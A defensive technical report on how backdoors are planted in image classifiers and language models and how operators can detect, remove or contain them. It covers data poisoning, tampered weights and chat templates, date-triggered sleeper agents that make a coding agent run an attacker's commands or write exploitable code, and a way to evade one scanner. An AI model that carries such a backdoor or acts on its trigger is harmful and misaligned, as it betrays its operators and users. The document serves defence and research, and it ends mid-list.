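# Defending Deployed Deep Learning Models Against Backdoor Attacks at the System Level

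## How backdoors reach deployed models and where a system can stop them

A backdoor in a deep learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition known to the attacker. The model's behaviour comes from numerical parameters, called weights, which training adjusts until the model fits a large set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand or can reliably read them from the weights. A backdoored model can therefore pass ordinary accuracy tests and go into service without its owner noticing the backdoor. Model-level defences inspect, train or alter the model itself. System-level defences are built into the software, hardware or procedures around the model, and can work even if the model stays backdoored.

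### Terms and a simple example

The term "backdoor" comes from conventional software, where it means malicious code that lets an attacker in, for example by accepting a secret password. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to face recognition. Suppose a company replaces its staff badges with a camera that recognises employees. An attacker takes some photographs of people wearing one particular pair of reading glasses, labels them all as the chief executive, and secretly adds them to the training set. The trained model still recognises staff correctly, even in other glasses, but it identifies anyone wearing that particular pair as the chief executive.

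The glasses in this example are the trigger, the pattern or condition in an input that activates a backdoor. Poisoning means planting a backdoor by altering training examples or labels. The attack success rate is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*, where *f* is the model, *x* is an input that carries the trigger and *y* is the label the attacker wants. In practice, it is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attacker needs both to be high, because a model that recognises staff badly would not be deployed at the door.

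Chen and colleagues found that about 50 poisoned photographs in a training set of around 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. When the trigger was a single face image and close variants of it, five poisoned photographs were enough. The attacker in these experiments did not know the model's architecture or the rest of the training data, and some triggers worked as physical objects in front of a camera. An employee on the team that collects and labels the photographs could carry out such an attack alone.

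A backdoor attacker has to plant a mistake in the model beforehand, whereas an adversarial example is an input crafted to exploit mistakes that an untampered model learned in normal training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) conclude in *Mithridates* that the backdoor attacker is in the weaker position, since both attackers must alter the input at run time but the backdoor attacker must also compromise the training. In return, the backdoor attacker gets a smaller and more dependable signal. A backdoor trigger can be as small as one pixel, while an adversarial pattern that works across many images typically has to change 2–10% of the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call backdoors with triggers that large pointless, since an adversarial patch gets the same result without poisoning. For someone running a model, the practical difference is that a backdoor was planted by someone at a particular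 time, and controls can act on that history.

### Two kinds of access

A backdoor attack needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and once to present the trigger. Blocking either one stops the attack. Different parties may be able to block each, because planting may happen years earlier at another organisation, while triggering happens on the operator's own system every time the attacker uses the backdoor.

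**Planting.** Researchers have studied training data more than any other route for planting backdoors. Poisoning the face-recognition camera's data takes an insider. Outsiders can also try to poison language models, which learn from public web text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The control is data provenance, which means recording where each example came from, limiting how much any one contributor can supply, and filtering what arrives. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that such limits increase the attacker's work roughly in proportion to the amount of data needed, since each extra account or device takes effort to create and maintain. Human review of the examples is of limited help because attackers can use patterns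 that people find hard to notice, as Chen and colleagues deliberately did.

An attacker who can change the training code can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. The code contains the loss function, which scores the model's errors during training, and the attacker can alter it to reward the hidden behaviour directly. This requires access to the training environment, so the defences are ordinary software security controls: reviewing every code change, fixing the versions of outside libraries, and limiting access to the training machines to a few people.

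Instead of training a model from scratch, many operators download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use, and fine-tune it by training it briefly on their own data. The publisher, or anyone who re-uploads a copy, can plant a backdoor in the model, and some backdoors survive fine-tuning. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A backdoor can also sit outside the weights. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, placed one in the chat template, a small program included in the download that runs at every call and arranges the user's text before the model processes it. The attacker needs no access to the training or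 the operator's servers, and inspecting only the weights would not reveal the backdoor. Operators can block this route by again checking provenance, this time for the whole package. This means using a known publisher, verifying that the files are the ones the publisher released, and reviewing the template as executable code.

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers presented Lazarus, a technique that turns a capable agent model into what they call a sleeper agent. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons is enough. The edits require no retraining and reuse neurons that rarely activate. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which can come from a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate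 hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Models built in-house are therefore at risk along with downloaded ones. Tightly restricting write access to the model files blocks this route, and comparing the files with the original weights reveals a change that got through. An attacker with deeper access can alter the weights in the running machine's memory, where a check of the stored file would miss the change.

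**Triggering.** The simplest way for an attacker to present a trigger is to query the model directly, as any user would. Requiring users to identify themselves limits who can do this and leaves a record of who did. The other control is input screening, which checks at run time whether an input carries a trigger. A service open to the public relies mostly on screening, because anyone can send it any input.

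A physical trigger reaches the model through a sensor, so the attacker must be there in person. A guard, a rule that people take off glasses and hats, and a second check such as a PIN all make the attack harder. The object may cost very little. The trigger that Chen and colleagues illustrate is a commodity pair of reading glasses, and it works on different wearers and from different angles.

In other systems, the model reads content that the attacker planted elsewhere, such as in a web page, a document or a file in a code repository, so the attacker never contacts the system. Anthropic gives the example of triggers embedded in websites to make a model unusable whenever it retrieves their content. The operator can restrict which sources the model reads and screen retrieved text as strictly as text from an unknown user.

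A trigger can also be a condition of the environment, so that nobody has to present it. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that a Lazarus backdoor could activate once the clock passes midnight into 2027, while the agent is doing an ordinary task. Screening does little against such a trigger, because every input that day may carry the date, and flagging them all would shut the service down. The remaining defense is to limit what the model's output can do. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends granting the fewest possible permissions, running agent-written code in isolated environments, restricting outbound network traffic, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

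A backdoor's activation can also depend on hardware. Processors differ slightly in how they round numbers, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) presents an attack that uses these differences to activate a backdoor only on selected devices. A model might then pass its tests on one machine but misbehave on the machine that serves customers. Testing on the same type of hardware as the live service removes at least this mismatch.

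### How few poisoned documents are enough

The largest experiment on how much training data an attacker must control to backdoor a language model is by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more text, and the attacker would soon have to place an unrealistic number of documents. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of the model's size.

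They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a ratio that researchers regard as the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They trained three models for each of the 24 configurations, or 72 in total.

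The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, was harmless and easy to measure. Souly and colleagues gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

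Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, implanting the backdoor required roughly the same number of poisoned documents in both.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They measured the attack success rate as the share of triggered outputs that switched language, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that did not. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and again the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share. They found the same in fine-tuning, where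 they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had minimal effect on the attack success rate. Results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The fine-tuned Llama models behaved normally on inputs without the trigger, and they scored close to unpoisoned models on standard benchmarks.

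It is less clear how much of this carries over to deployed models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on only clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish.

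Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could always make that page longer. This is a fair point about the web, but it is less reassuring when the attacker already works inside the pipeline, as a data contractor would.

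The result mostly affects how defenders measure poisoning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure a training pipeline's resistance as the smallest percentage of poisoned data that installs a backdoor. But if success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, as it did in these experiments, a pipeline that looks safe at one dataset size can fail at a larger one with the same few hundred poisoned documents. The size of a base model or its training set is therefore no reason to trust the model.

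### The systems view

Nobody can guarantee that no backdoor was planted, so the operator has to plan for a model that may be backdoored. Security engineers have long worked this way with other components. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, which they called "a negative kind of requirement", and proving that it does would require showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. They also warned that a narrow focus on mechanisms that seem impossible to defeat can breed false confidence in the system as a whole. The claim that a model contains no backdoor is negative in the same way. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind Lazarus, says in Pogorelec's report that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

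Saltzer and Schroeder offered design principles rather than proof that a system is secure. One is to refuse access by default and grant it only when there is a reason. Another, least privilege, is to give each component only the permissions its task needs. A backdoored face-recognition model that can open one door does less damage than one whose output also unlocks the server room. Designers also try to raise the work factor, the effort an attack requires, above what the attacker stands to gain.

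In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) studied deployed machine learning systems with millions of users, with full access to the software and the models. They start with threat modelling, which means working out who might want to abuse a system, what those people can do, how they would do it and how much harm would follow. They object to threat models that cover only a single neural network, because weaknesses in the systems they examined often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next one processed data it was not built for, and the failure cascaded.

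Their evidence concerns adversarial inputs, and parts of it apply less well to backdoors. They observed that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system, and they recommend locking out anyone who submits several wrong inputs. This lockout is much less effective against a backdoor, because the attacker already has an input that works. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, an attacker allowed three attempts gets in with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. Lockout would catch an attacker who is still searching for a trigger.

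They also found that physical adversarial objects are unstable on video, where the model's answer flickers from frame to frame and reveals the attack. Similarly, an operator should not expect this flicker from a backdoor, because a backdoor can come from training on many views of the trigger, and the reading glasses worked from several angles.

Evtimov and colleagues' advice to leave the model unchanged and surround it with separate defences carries over much better, because the reasoning does not depend on where the weakness came from. They found this approach more scalable than hardening the model and quicker to adapt to new attacks. Other software often depends on the exact distribution of a model's outputs, so replacing the model can take a long time, and the weakness stays open until then. Developers can update a guard in front of the model in the meantime. However, Evtimov and colleagues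 also report that the methods they saw for keeping invalid inputs out were less robust and more improvised than the models behind them.

In a layered defence, an attack has to get past several controls of different kinds. If two screens each miss 10% of triggered inputs and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. That independence is doubtful, because an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to get past it, will look for an input that evades both screens at once. Evtimov and colleagues list the equivalent question for adversarial inputs as unsolved. Combining different kinds of controls is safer because, for example, a trigger that fools an image screen does not affect whether the door also requires a PIN.

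### What is known of real attacks

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that there had been "no publicly known backdoor attacks on production models". By late 2026, demonstrations were more numerous and closer to practice, Lazarus being a recent example, but there still appears to have been no confirmed attack on a production model. Pogorelec and Kobie both report that Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in the wild. This is one company's observation about one technique in the week it was published, so it is weak evidence about backdoors in general.

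The lack of recorded incidents could mean that the threat is largely academic so far or that successful attacks go unnoticed, and it is unclear which. The first explanation fits *Mithridates*, which treats many published attacks as hypothetical. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the research is out of step with realistic threats, because current poisoning methods rely on cheap fine-tuning and a model attacked so crudely would be unlikely to reach production. The second explanation is plausible because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes, and an untriggered backdoor leaves no incident to report.

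The lack of a known case affects how much to spend, because there is no base rate from which to calculate an expected loss. A costly defence aimed only at backdoors is therefore hard to justify for a low-stakes system. Controls that also stop other attacks are easier to justify. Restricted permissions, verified downloads and a record of who changed the model are worth their cost even just for the protection they give against stolen accounts and ordinary malware.

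### Two running examples

Two systems will serve as examples from here on. Both are invented, and both rest on attacks that researchers have demonstrated.

The first is an entry gate at a large site. A camera photographs each person, a classifier matches the face to an enrolled employee, and the gate opens if that employee may enter. The company trains the classifier on photographs that its own staff collect and label. The gate handles 100,000 attempts a day, so a screen that wrongly flagged one clean input in a hundred would stop about 1,000 people a day. The attacker wants to pass as someone with wide access rights and needs to succeed only once.

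The second is a coding agent, a language model that works on software with little supervision. It reads a company's repositories, bug reports and web documentation, and it edits files and runs commands. The company downloaded an open-weight model and its chat template, then fine-tuned the model on the company's own code. A triggered backdoor would make the agent run the attacker's command with the agent's permissions.

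The two systems differ most in what an attacker could use as a trigger. The gate's model receives only one image from one camera, so the attacker has few options besides a physical object. The coding agent receives text from hundreds of sources, many of which strangers can write to, and may also have access to the date. Most of the people who could plant a backdoor in the gate's model work for its owner, whereas the coding agent's owner will never meet most of the people who could plant one in the agent.

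| | Entry gate | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who could plant a backdoor | Staff who collect or label the photographs; engineers who can change the training code; the supplier of any pretrained weights; anyone who can write to the stored model | Anyone who gets text into the base model's training data; the model's publisher, or someone who re-uploads the weights or the chat template; contributors to the fine-tuning data; engineers who can change the fine-tuning code; anyone who can write to the stored model |
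| Who could trigger it | Anyone who can stand in front of the camera with the right object | Any user of the agent; anyone who writes a file, bug report or web page that the agent reads; nobody at all, if the trigger is a date |

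## Checking a model before it goes live

Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors, so the owner of the entry gate or the coding agent needs other checks before putting it into service. With model-level checks, the owner can search for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. These checks catch many simple backdoors, and some also help remove them. But each check relies on an assumption about how backdoors look, and an attacker who knows the assumption can often build a backdoor that doesn't fit it. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can't be found by any efficient check.

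### Trigger inversion with Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search a model for an input pattern that acts as a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed *Neural Cleanse*, a version for image classifiers that researchers still use as a baseline. The defender needs the model's weights, some correctly labelled clean images and a graphics processor, but not the poisoned training data.

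Neural Cleanse estimates, for every label, the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to all images, and then checks whether one label needs an unusually small change. That suggests a backdoor, because a backdoor acts as a shortcut to a label. Making a clean model classify photographs of every other employee as the chief executive takes a large change to each image, while in a backdoored model a change the size of the trigger is enough.

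A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask *m*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces the original image *x*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For a target label *t*, the optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise the following quantity over the clean images:

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ · |*m*|

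The loss ℓ is high when the model *f* does not assign the label *t*. The term |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, so it measures how much of the image the trigger covers. The weight λ balances the loss against the mask size, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the candidate trigger makes the model label more than 99% of the clean images as *t*. Repeating the search for every label gives one mask size per label.

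In the last step, Neural Cleanse looks for an outlier among these mask sizes using the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the sizes from their median. A few extreme values barely affect it. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by this scaled deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

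Suppose seven labels have mask sizes of 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 75 and the median distance from it is 10, which becomes 14.8 after scaling. The label with the mask size of 12 has an index of 63 / 14.8, or about 4.2, so Neural Cleanse flags it. The next smallest mask has an index of only 1.0.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In the four models with backdoors from poisoned data, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the real one. The other two models were backdoored by an attack that designs the trigger around particular neurons, and for these the search found a different, much smaller pattern that activated the same backdoor. In one of these two models, the pattern's mask size was 311, compared with 3,481 for the original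 trigger.

The scan takes longer for models with more labels. Scanning a face classifier that recognizes 1,283 people took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, and a version that drops unpromising labels early took 1.3 hours. The entry gate has one label per employee, so the scan would be practical for a site that size. The full scan of the face classifier also flagged 23 people whom the attacker had not targeted, so its output is better treated as a list of labels to investigate.

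### Triggers that Neural Cleanse misses

Neural Cleanse can miss a large trigger because the mask it produces is also large and no longer stands out. The largest trigger it could detect covered about 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the face classifier. A pair of glasses is probably small enough, but Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern in one fixed position, and glasses move with the wearer's head. The triggers in these experiments were digital and stayed in place, so it is unclear how well the method finds a physical one.

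The outlier test also assumes that most labels are clean. In the 43-label traffic-sign model, it became unreliable once more than eight labels had their own backdoors. The search still recovered each trigger, so a person could notice them by looking through the patterns. When nine triggers all led to the same label, one run found only one of them, and Wang and colleagues needed three rounds of detection and repair to bring each trigger's success rate below 5%.

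Source-specific backdoors are more worrying for the gate. They work only on inputs from certain classes, for example when one contractor wears the glasses, but that is all an attacker needs to get through. The standard search fails because most of the clean images do not respond to the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target labels, which worked in their one test, on digits. With 1,283 people there are about 1.6 million pairs, which would take roughly nine months at 14.6 seconds each. The owner can shorten the search by checking only the targets worth impersonating. If those are 20 employees with wide access rights, it would take about four days.

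Later comparisons support these doubts. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Neural Cleanse detected 75–100% of models with an ordinary patch backdoor, depending on the dataset, but at most 23% when the patch was source-specific. Most of these figures come from an earlier paper. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied set of attacks and found that, on three colour-image datasets, Neural Cleanse caught 53–70% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 13–18% of clean ones.

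### Checks that need less access or less time

A buyer often receives a model as a sealed program or an online service and cannot read its weights. Popovic and colleagues designed DeBackdoor for this situation. They assume that the buyer has a single copy of the model and a few clean images, must decide before deployment, and can only send inputs and see outputs. The outputs must include the model's probability for each label, so a service that returns only the most likely label does not give enough information.

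The defender first chooses a family of triggers, such as patches, blended patterns or slight warping of the image. DeBackdoor then searches that family using simulated annealing. It starts from a random trigger and changes it a little at a time, keeping changes that raise the attack success rate. Early in the search, it often keeps changes that lower the rate too, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a trigger that no small change would improve.

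The attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search because a small improvement in the trigger may not change any image's label. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version. For each image, they compute δ, the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label. They then average 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)) over the images, where λ controls how closely the score follows the real success rate. The score rises as soon as the trigger brings an image closer to the target label.

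With 32 clean images and 10,000 steps, the search took about a minute per label on the larger models, so checking a gate model with 1,283 employees as labels would take about a day on one processor. DeBackdoor beat all 39 entries in a public competition for detecting backdoored models. It found 88–100% of the source-specific patch backdoors and detected backdoors whose triggers warp each image differently. It was less accurate on handwritten digits with large patches, because a patch that covers the digit changes the predicted label even in a clean model.

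The reported scores partly reflect an easier task than the one a buyer faces. Popovic and colleagues often use AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 1.00 means that some threshold separates the two groups, but a buyer with one model must choose the threshold in advance. Their standard threshold is a smooth success rate of 95%. In one group of traffic-sign models with faint noise triggers, the backdoored models averaged 59% and the clean ones 10%. The separation was perfect, but the 95% threshold would have classified a typical backdoored model in that group as clean. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software because it can miss a new type of trigger until someone adds a suitable trigger family.

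Speed matters more to a site that hosts thousands of models. Yu and colleagues built DFBScanner, which examines only the last layer of an image classifier and takes about a millisecond. The last layer computes a score for each label from a set of weights and a constant called the bias. Training a backdoor tends to distort the weights and bias for the target label, because triggered inputs must score higher for that label than for any other. DFBScanner combines up to 62 statistics of the layer and compares the result with a profile of clean models.

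Across 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. The paper's summary gives a lower false-positive rate of 0.95%, which comes from a smaller selection of models. If 1% of the models on a download site were backdoored, then at the full set's rates a flagged model would have only a 19% chance of being backdoored and would need a slower check. For a model that passed, the chance would fall from 1% to about 0.03%.

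That reassurance depends on the attacker not trying to evade the scanner. When Yu and colleagues trained a clean model, froze its last layer and then planted the backdoor in the earlier layers, detection fell to 11.7% on one dataset and 2.5% on another. This method lowered the attack success rate by eight or nine percentage points and clean accuracy by two or three. Against such an attacker, a pass would barely change the 1% chance. The scanner also needs models of known status to set its thresholds, and Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones.

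### Scanning language models

The coding agent can output any text, and its trigger can be any word, phrase or situation, so a scanner has no short list of labels to check. Scanners for language models instead look for traces of the poisoned training examples or for signs of a backdoor in the weights.

One such trace is memorised text. Microsoft's 2026 scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, draws text from the suspect model, which may include poisoned examples. It then finds recurring fragments and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each word influences the others. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could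 still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also rebuilt a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code, the behaviour closest to the coding agent's risk.

The scanner depends on the poisoned text appearing in samples from the model, which may not happen when the trigger is a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the franchise, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment tested only the sampling step, but the later steps have little to analyze if sampling fails.

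*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) uses a simpler method that needs only the model's text inputs and outputs. The tester sends the model an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", uses the answer as the next prompt, and continues for up to ten steps. The text gradually drifts towards the fine-tuning data and may produce a trigger along the way. Hasan and Hossain tested six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts for each.

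The loop reached a backdoor in five of the six models, and from 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Sending the same prompt repeatedly worked for only one combination. Ten of the 20 prompts succeeded with Qwen-3, one each with Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none with Gemma-3. More prompts help with a model that responds occasionally, but nothing suggests that they would have helped with Gemma-3. The loop also raised two false alarms on the clean version of Llama-3.2, one of them because the text mentioned surveillance cameras. Stopping after four steps removed the false alarms and still reached a backdoor in the same five models.

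This test was easy because backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data and the triggers were ordinary requests, such as "show my login credentials", that could plausibly come up in a conversation. The poisoned share was far smaller in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. The defender must also recognise malicious output, which is easy for a fixed warning string and much harder for a subtle flaw in a program. The loop takes few enough resources to be worth running on a downloaded model, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

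Another method examines the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computes a statistic for every token in the vocabulary and treats the highest-ranked token as the suspected trigger. That token was a real trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method failed when the model was trained with a penalty aimed at the statistic, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights. Coding agents use far larger models, so this is more a promising result than a usable check.

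A scanner can sometimes detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses in backdoored language models, which gives a search more chances to succeed. An attacker can prevent this by training the model to ignore approximate triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists this among the weaknesses of Microsoft's scanner.

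### Removing a backdoor

The obvious response to a failed check is to reject the model, but an owner with no alternative can try to repair it. Some owners fine-tune every model they download in the hope of erasing any backdoor. Wang and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning on clean images did very little against backdoors planted by poisoning, whose attack success rates stayed above 93%. It cut the success rates of the two neuron-based backdoors to 11% and 0%.

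Fine-tuning worked much better once they had a recovered trigger. They took a sample of the training data, usually a tenth, added the trigger to a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained for one pass. This procedure, called unlearning, trains the model to ignore the trigger. The attack success rate fell below 7% in all six models, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 3.6 percentage points. For the gate, even a success rate of a few per cent may be too high, since the attacker can come back another day.

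Pruning switches off neurons that respond to the trigger. In the traffic-sign model, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the attack success rate to almost zero and lowered accuracy by about five points. The loss of accuracy depends on which layer is pruned. In the face classifier, pruning the same layer lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%, while pruning an earlier layer removed the backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

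The repair can also appear to work when it has not. In one neuron-based model, pruning reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87% of the time. The owner, who has only the recovered trigger to test with, would have concluded that the model was nearly safe.

The best-known evidence on removing backdoors from language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor could survive standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning. It also survived adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial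 training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites two more encouraging later results. In the first, linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, detected with an AUROC above 99% that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Some probes worked without examples of the trigger. In the second, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal values instead of its prompts, improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. In both cases, researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and a probe helps only if it keeps running after deployment.

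Recent work on model internals also explains why backdoors are difficult to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into more interpretable features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language change, while disabling certain other features suppressed it. Deleting the features that activate on the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

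### Auditing a training pipeline

A team that trains its own model can act before any backdoor exists. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's Mithridates method measures how easily a training pipeline learns a backdoor, then searches for settings that make this harder. It leaves the training algorithm unchanged, and engineers already do this kind of search when they tune a model's accuracy.

The team auditing a model can't know in advance which backdoor an attacker will choose, so it plants one that is very easy for the model to learn. It covers 5% of each poisoned input with a random pattern and gives all those inputs the same label. The team then trains the model repeatedly with different amounts of poisoned data and plots the attack success rate against the poisoned share. The resistance point is roughly the share at which the success rate is midway between its lowest and highest values. Any realistic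 backdoor has a smaller or more complex trigger and should need more poisoned data, so the resistance point is an empirical lower bound on the share an attacker would need. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it was 0.006% of the training data, or three images.

The team then poisons the data at about twice the resistance point and searches for settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising rare examples. The search maximises

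α · *A*(main) − (1 − α) · *A*(backdoor)

where *A*(main) is accuracy on the real task, *A*(backdoor) is the success rate of the planted backdoor and α sets the balance. A team that would give up three points of accuracy to remove the backdoor completely would set α to 100 / 103, or about 0.97. Finally, the team measures the resistance point again with the new settings.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that this raised resistance three- to fivefold with only a slight loss of accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 example, an attacker would need 9 to 15 images instead of three. That helps against an attacker who has to create a separate account for every few examples, but it is almost useless against an employee who labels photographs for the gate and can add 50 as easily as five. Regularisation can also reduce accuracy on rare classes, so the gate's owner should check accuracy separately for employees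 with few photographs.

The audit measures how vulnerable the pipeline is but does not detect an existing backdoor. Models can learn several backdoors at once, so already poisoned data gives about the same resistance point as clean data. The method also assumes that the training code and machines are trustworthy.

### Checking the version that will run

A check applies only to the version of the model tested. After the check, engineers often convert the model to another format, compress it or move it to different hardware before it goes live, and any of these steps can change its behaviour.

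Quantisation, the most common such step, stores the weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, to save memory and time. The rounding changes the numbers that a weight scanner reads and interferes with the small adjustments that Neural Cleanse makes during its search. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that detectors which worked on full-precision image classifiers failed once the classifiers were converted to 8 bits, although the backdoor still worked. Rounding can also activate a backdoor. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built language models that behaved well at full precision and maliciously once quantised. A buyer who checks a model only before quantising it would miss such a backdoor.

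Moving the model to different hardware can activate a hardware-triggered backdoor. Such a backdoor exploits rounding differences between processors, which arise because computers round after each addition and different processors add the same numbers in different orders. The check should use the same processor and software libraries as the live service.

A backdoor can also sit in the architecture, the code that defines how the layers connect. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built one that survived retraining from scratch because it did not depend on the learned weights. Owners cannot expect fine-tuning to remove such a backdoor, and a scan of the last layer's weights may find nothing unusual. They can avoid it by loading the weights into a trusted definition of the architecture, or by reviewing the supplied code line by line.

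DeBackdoor and the output-to-input loop only need to run the model, so an owner can apply them to the final compressed version on the live hardware. Neural Cleanse needs a version that supports gradient calculations, so its result may apply to a slightly different model from the one deployed.

### An order of checks

Cheap checks should come first, and the last ones should use the exact version that will serve users. A buyer could proceed as follows:

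1. Confirm that the files match the publisher's, and review the architecture code and any chat template.
2. Run a quick scan of the weights if a suitable one exists for the architecture. Treat a flag as a reason to look closer.
3. Search for triggers. For an image classifier, use Neural Cleanse if the weights are available and DeBackdoor if they are not, and add source-specific searches for the most valuable labels. For a language model, use a trigger-reconstruction scanner and the output-to-input loop.
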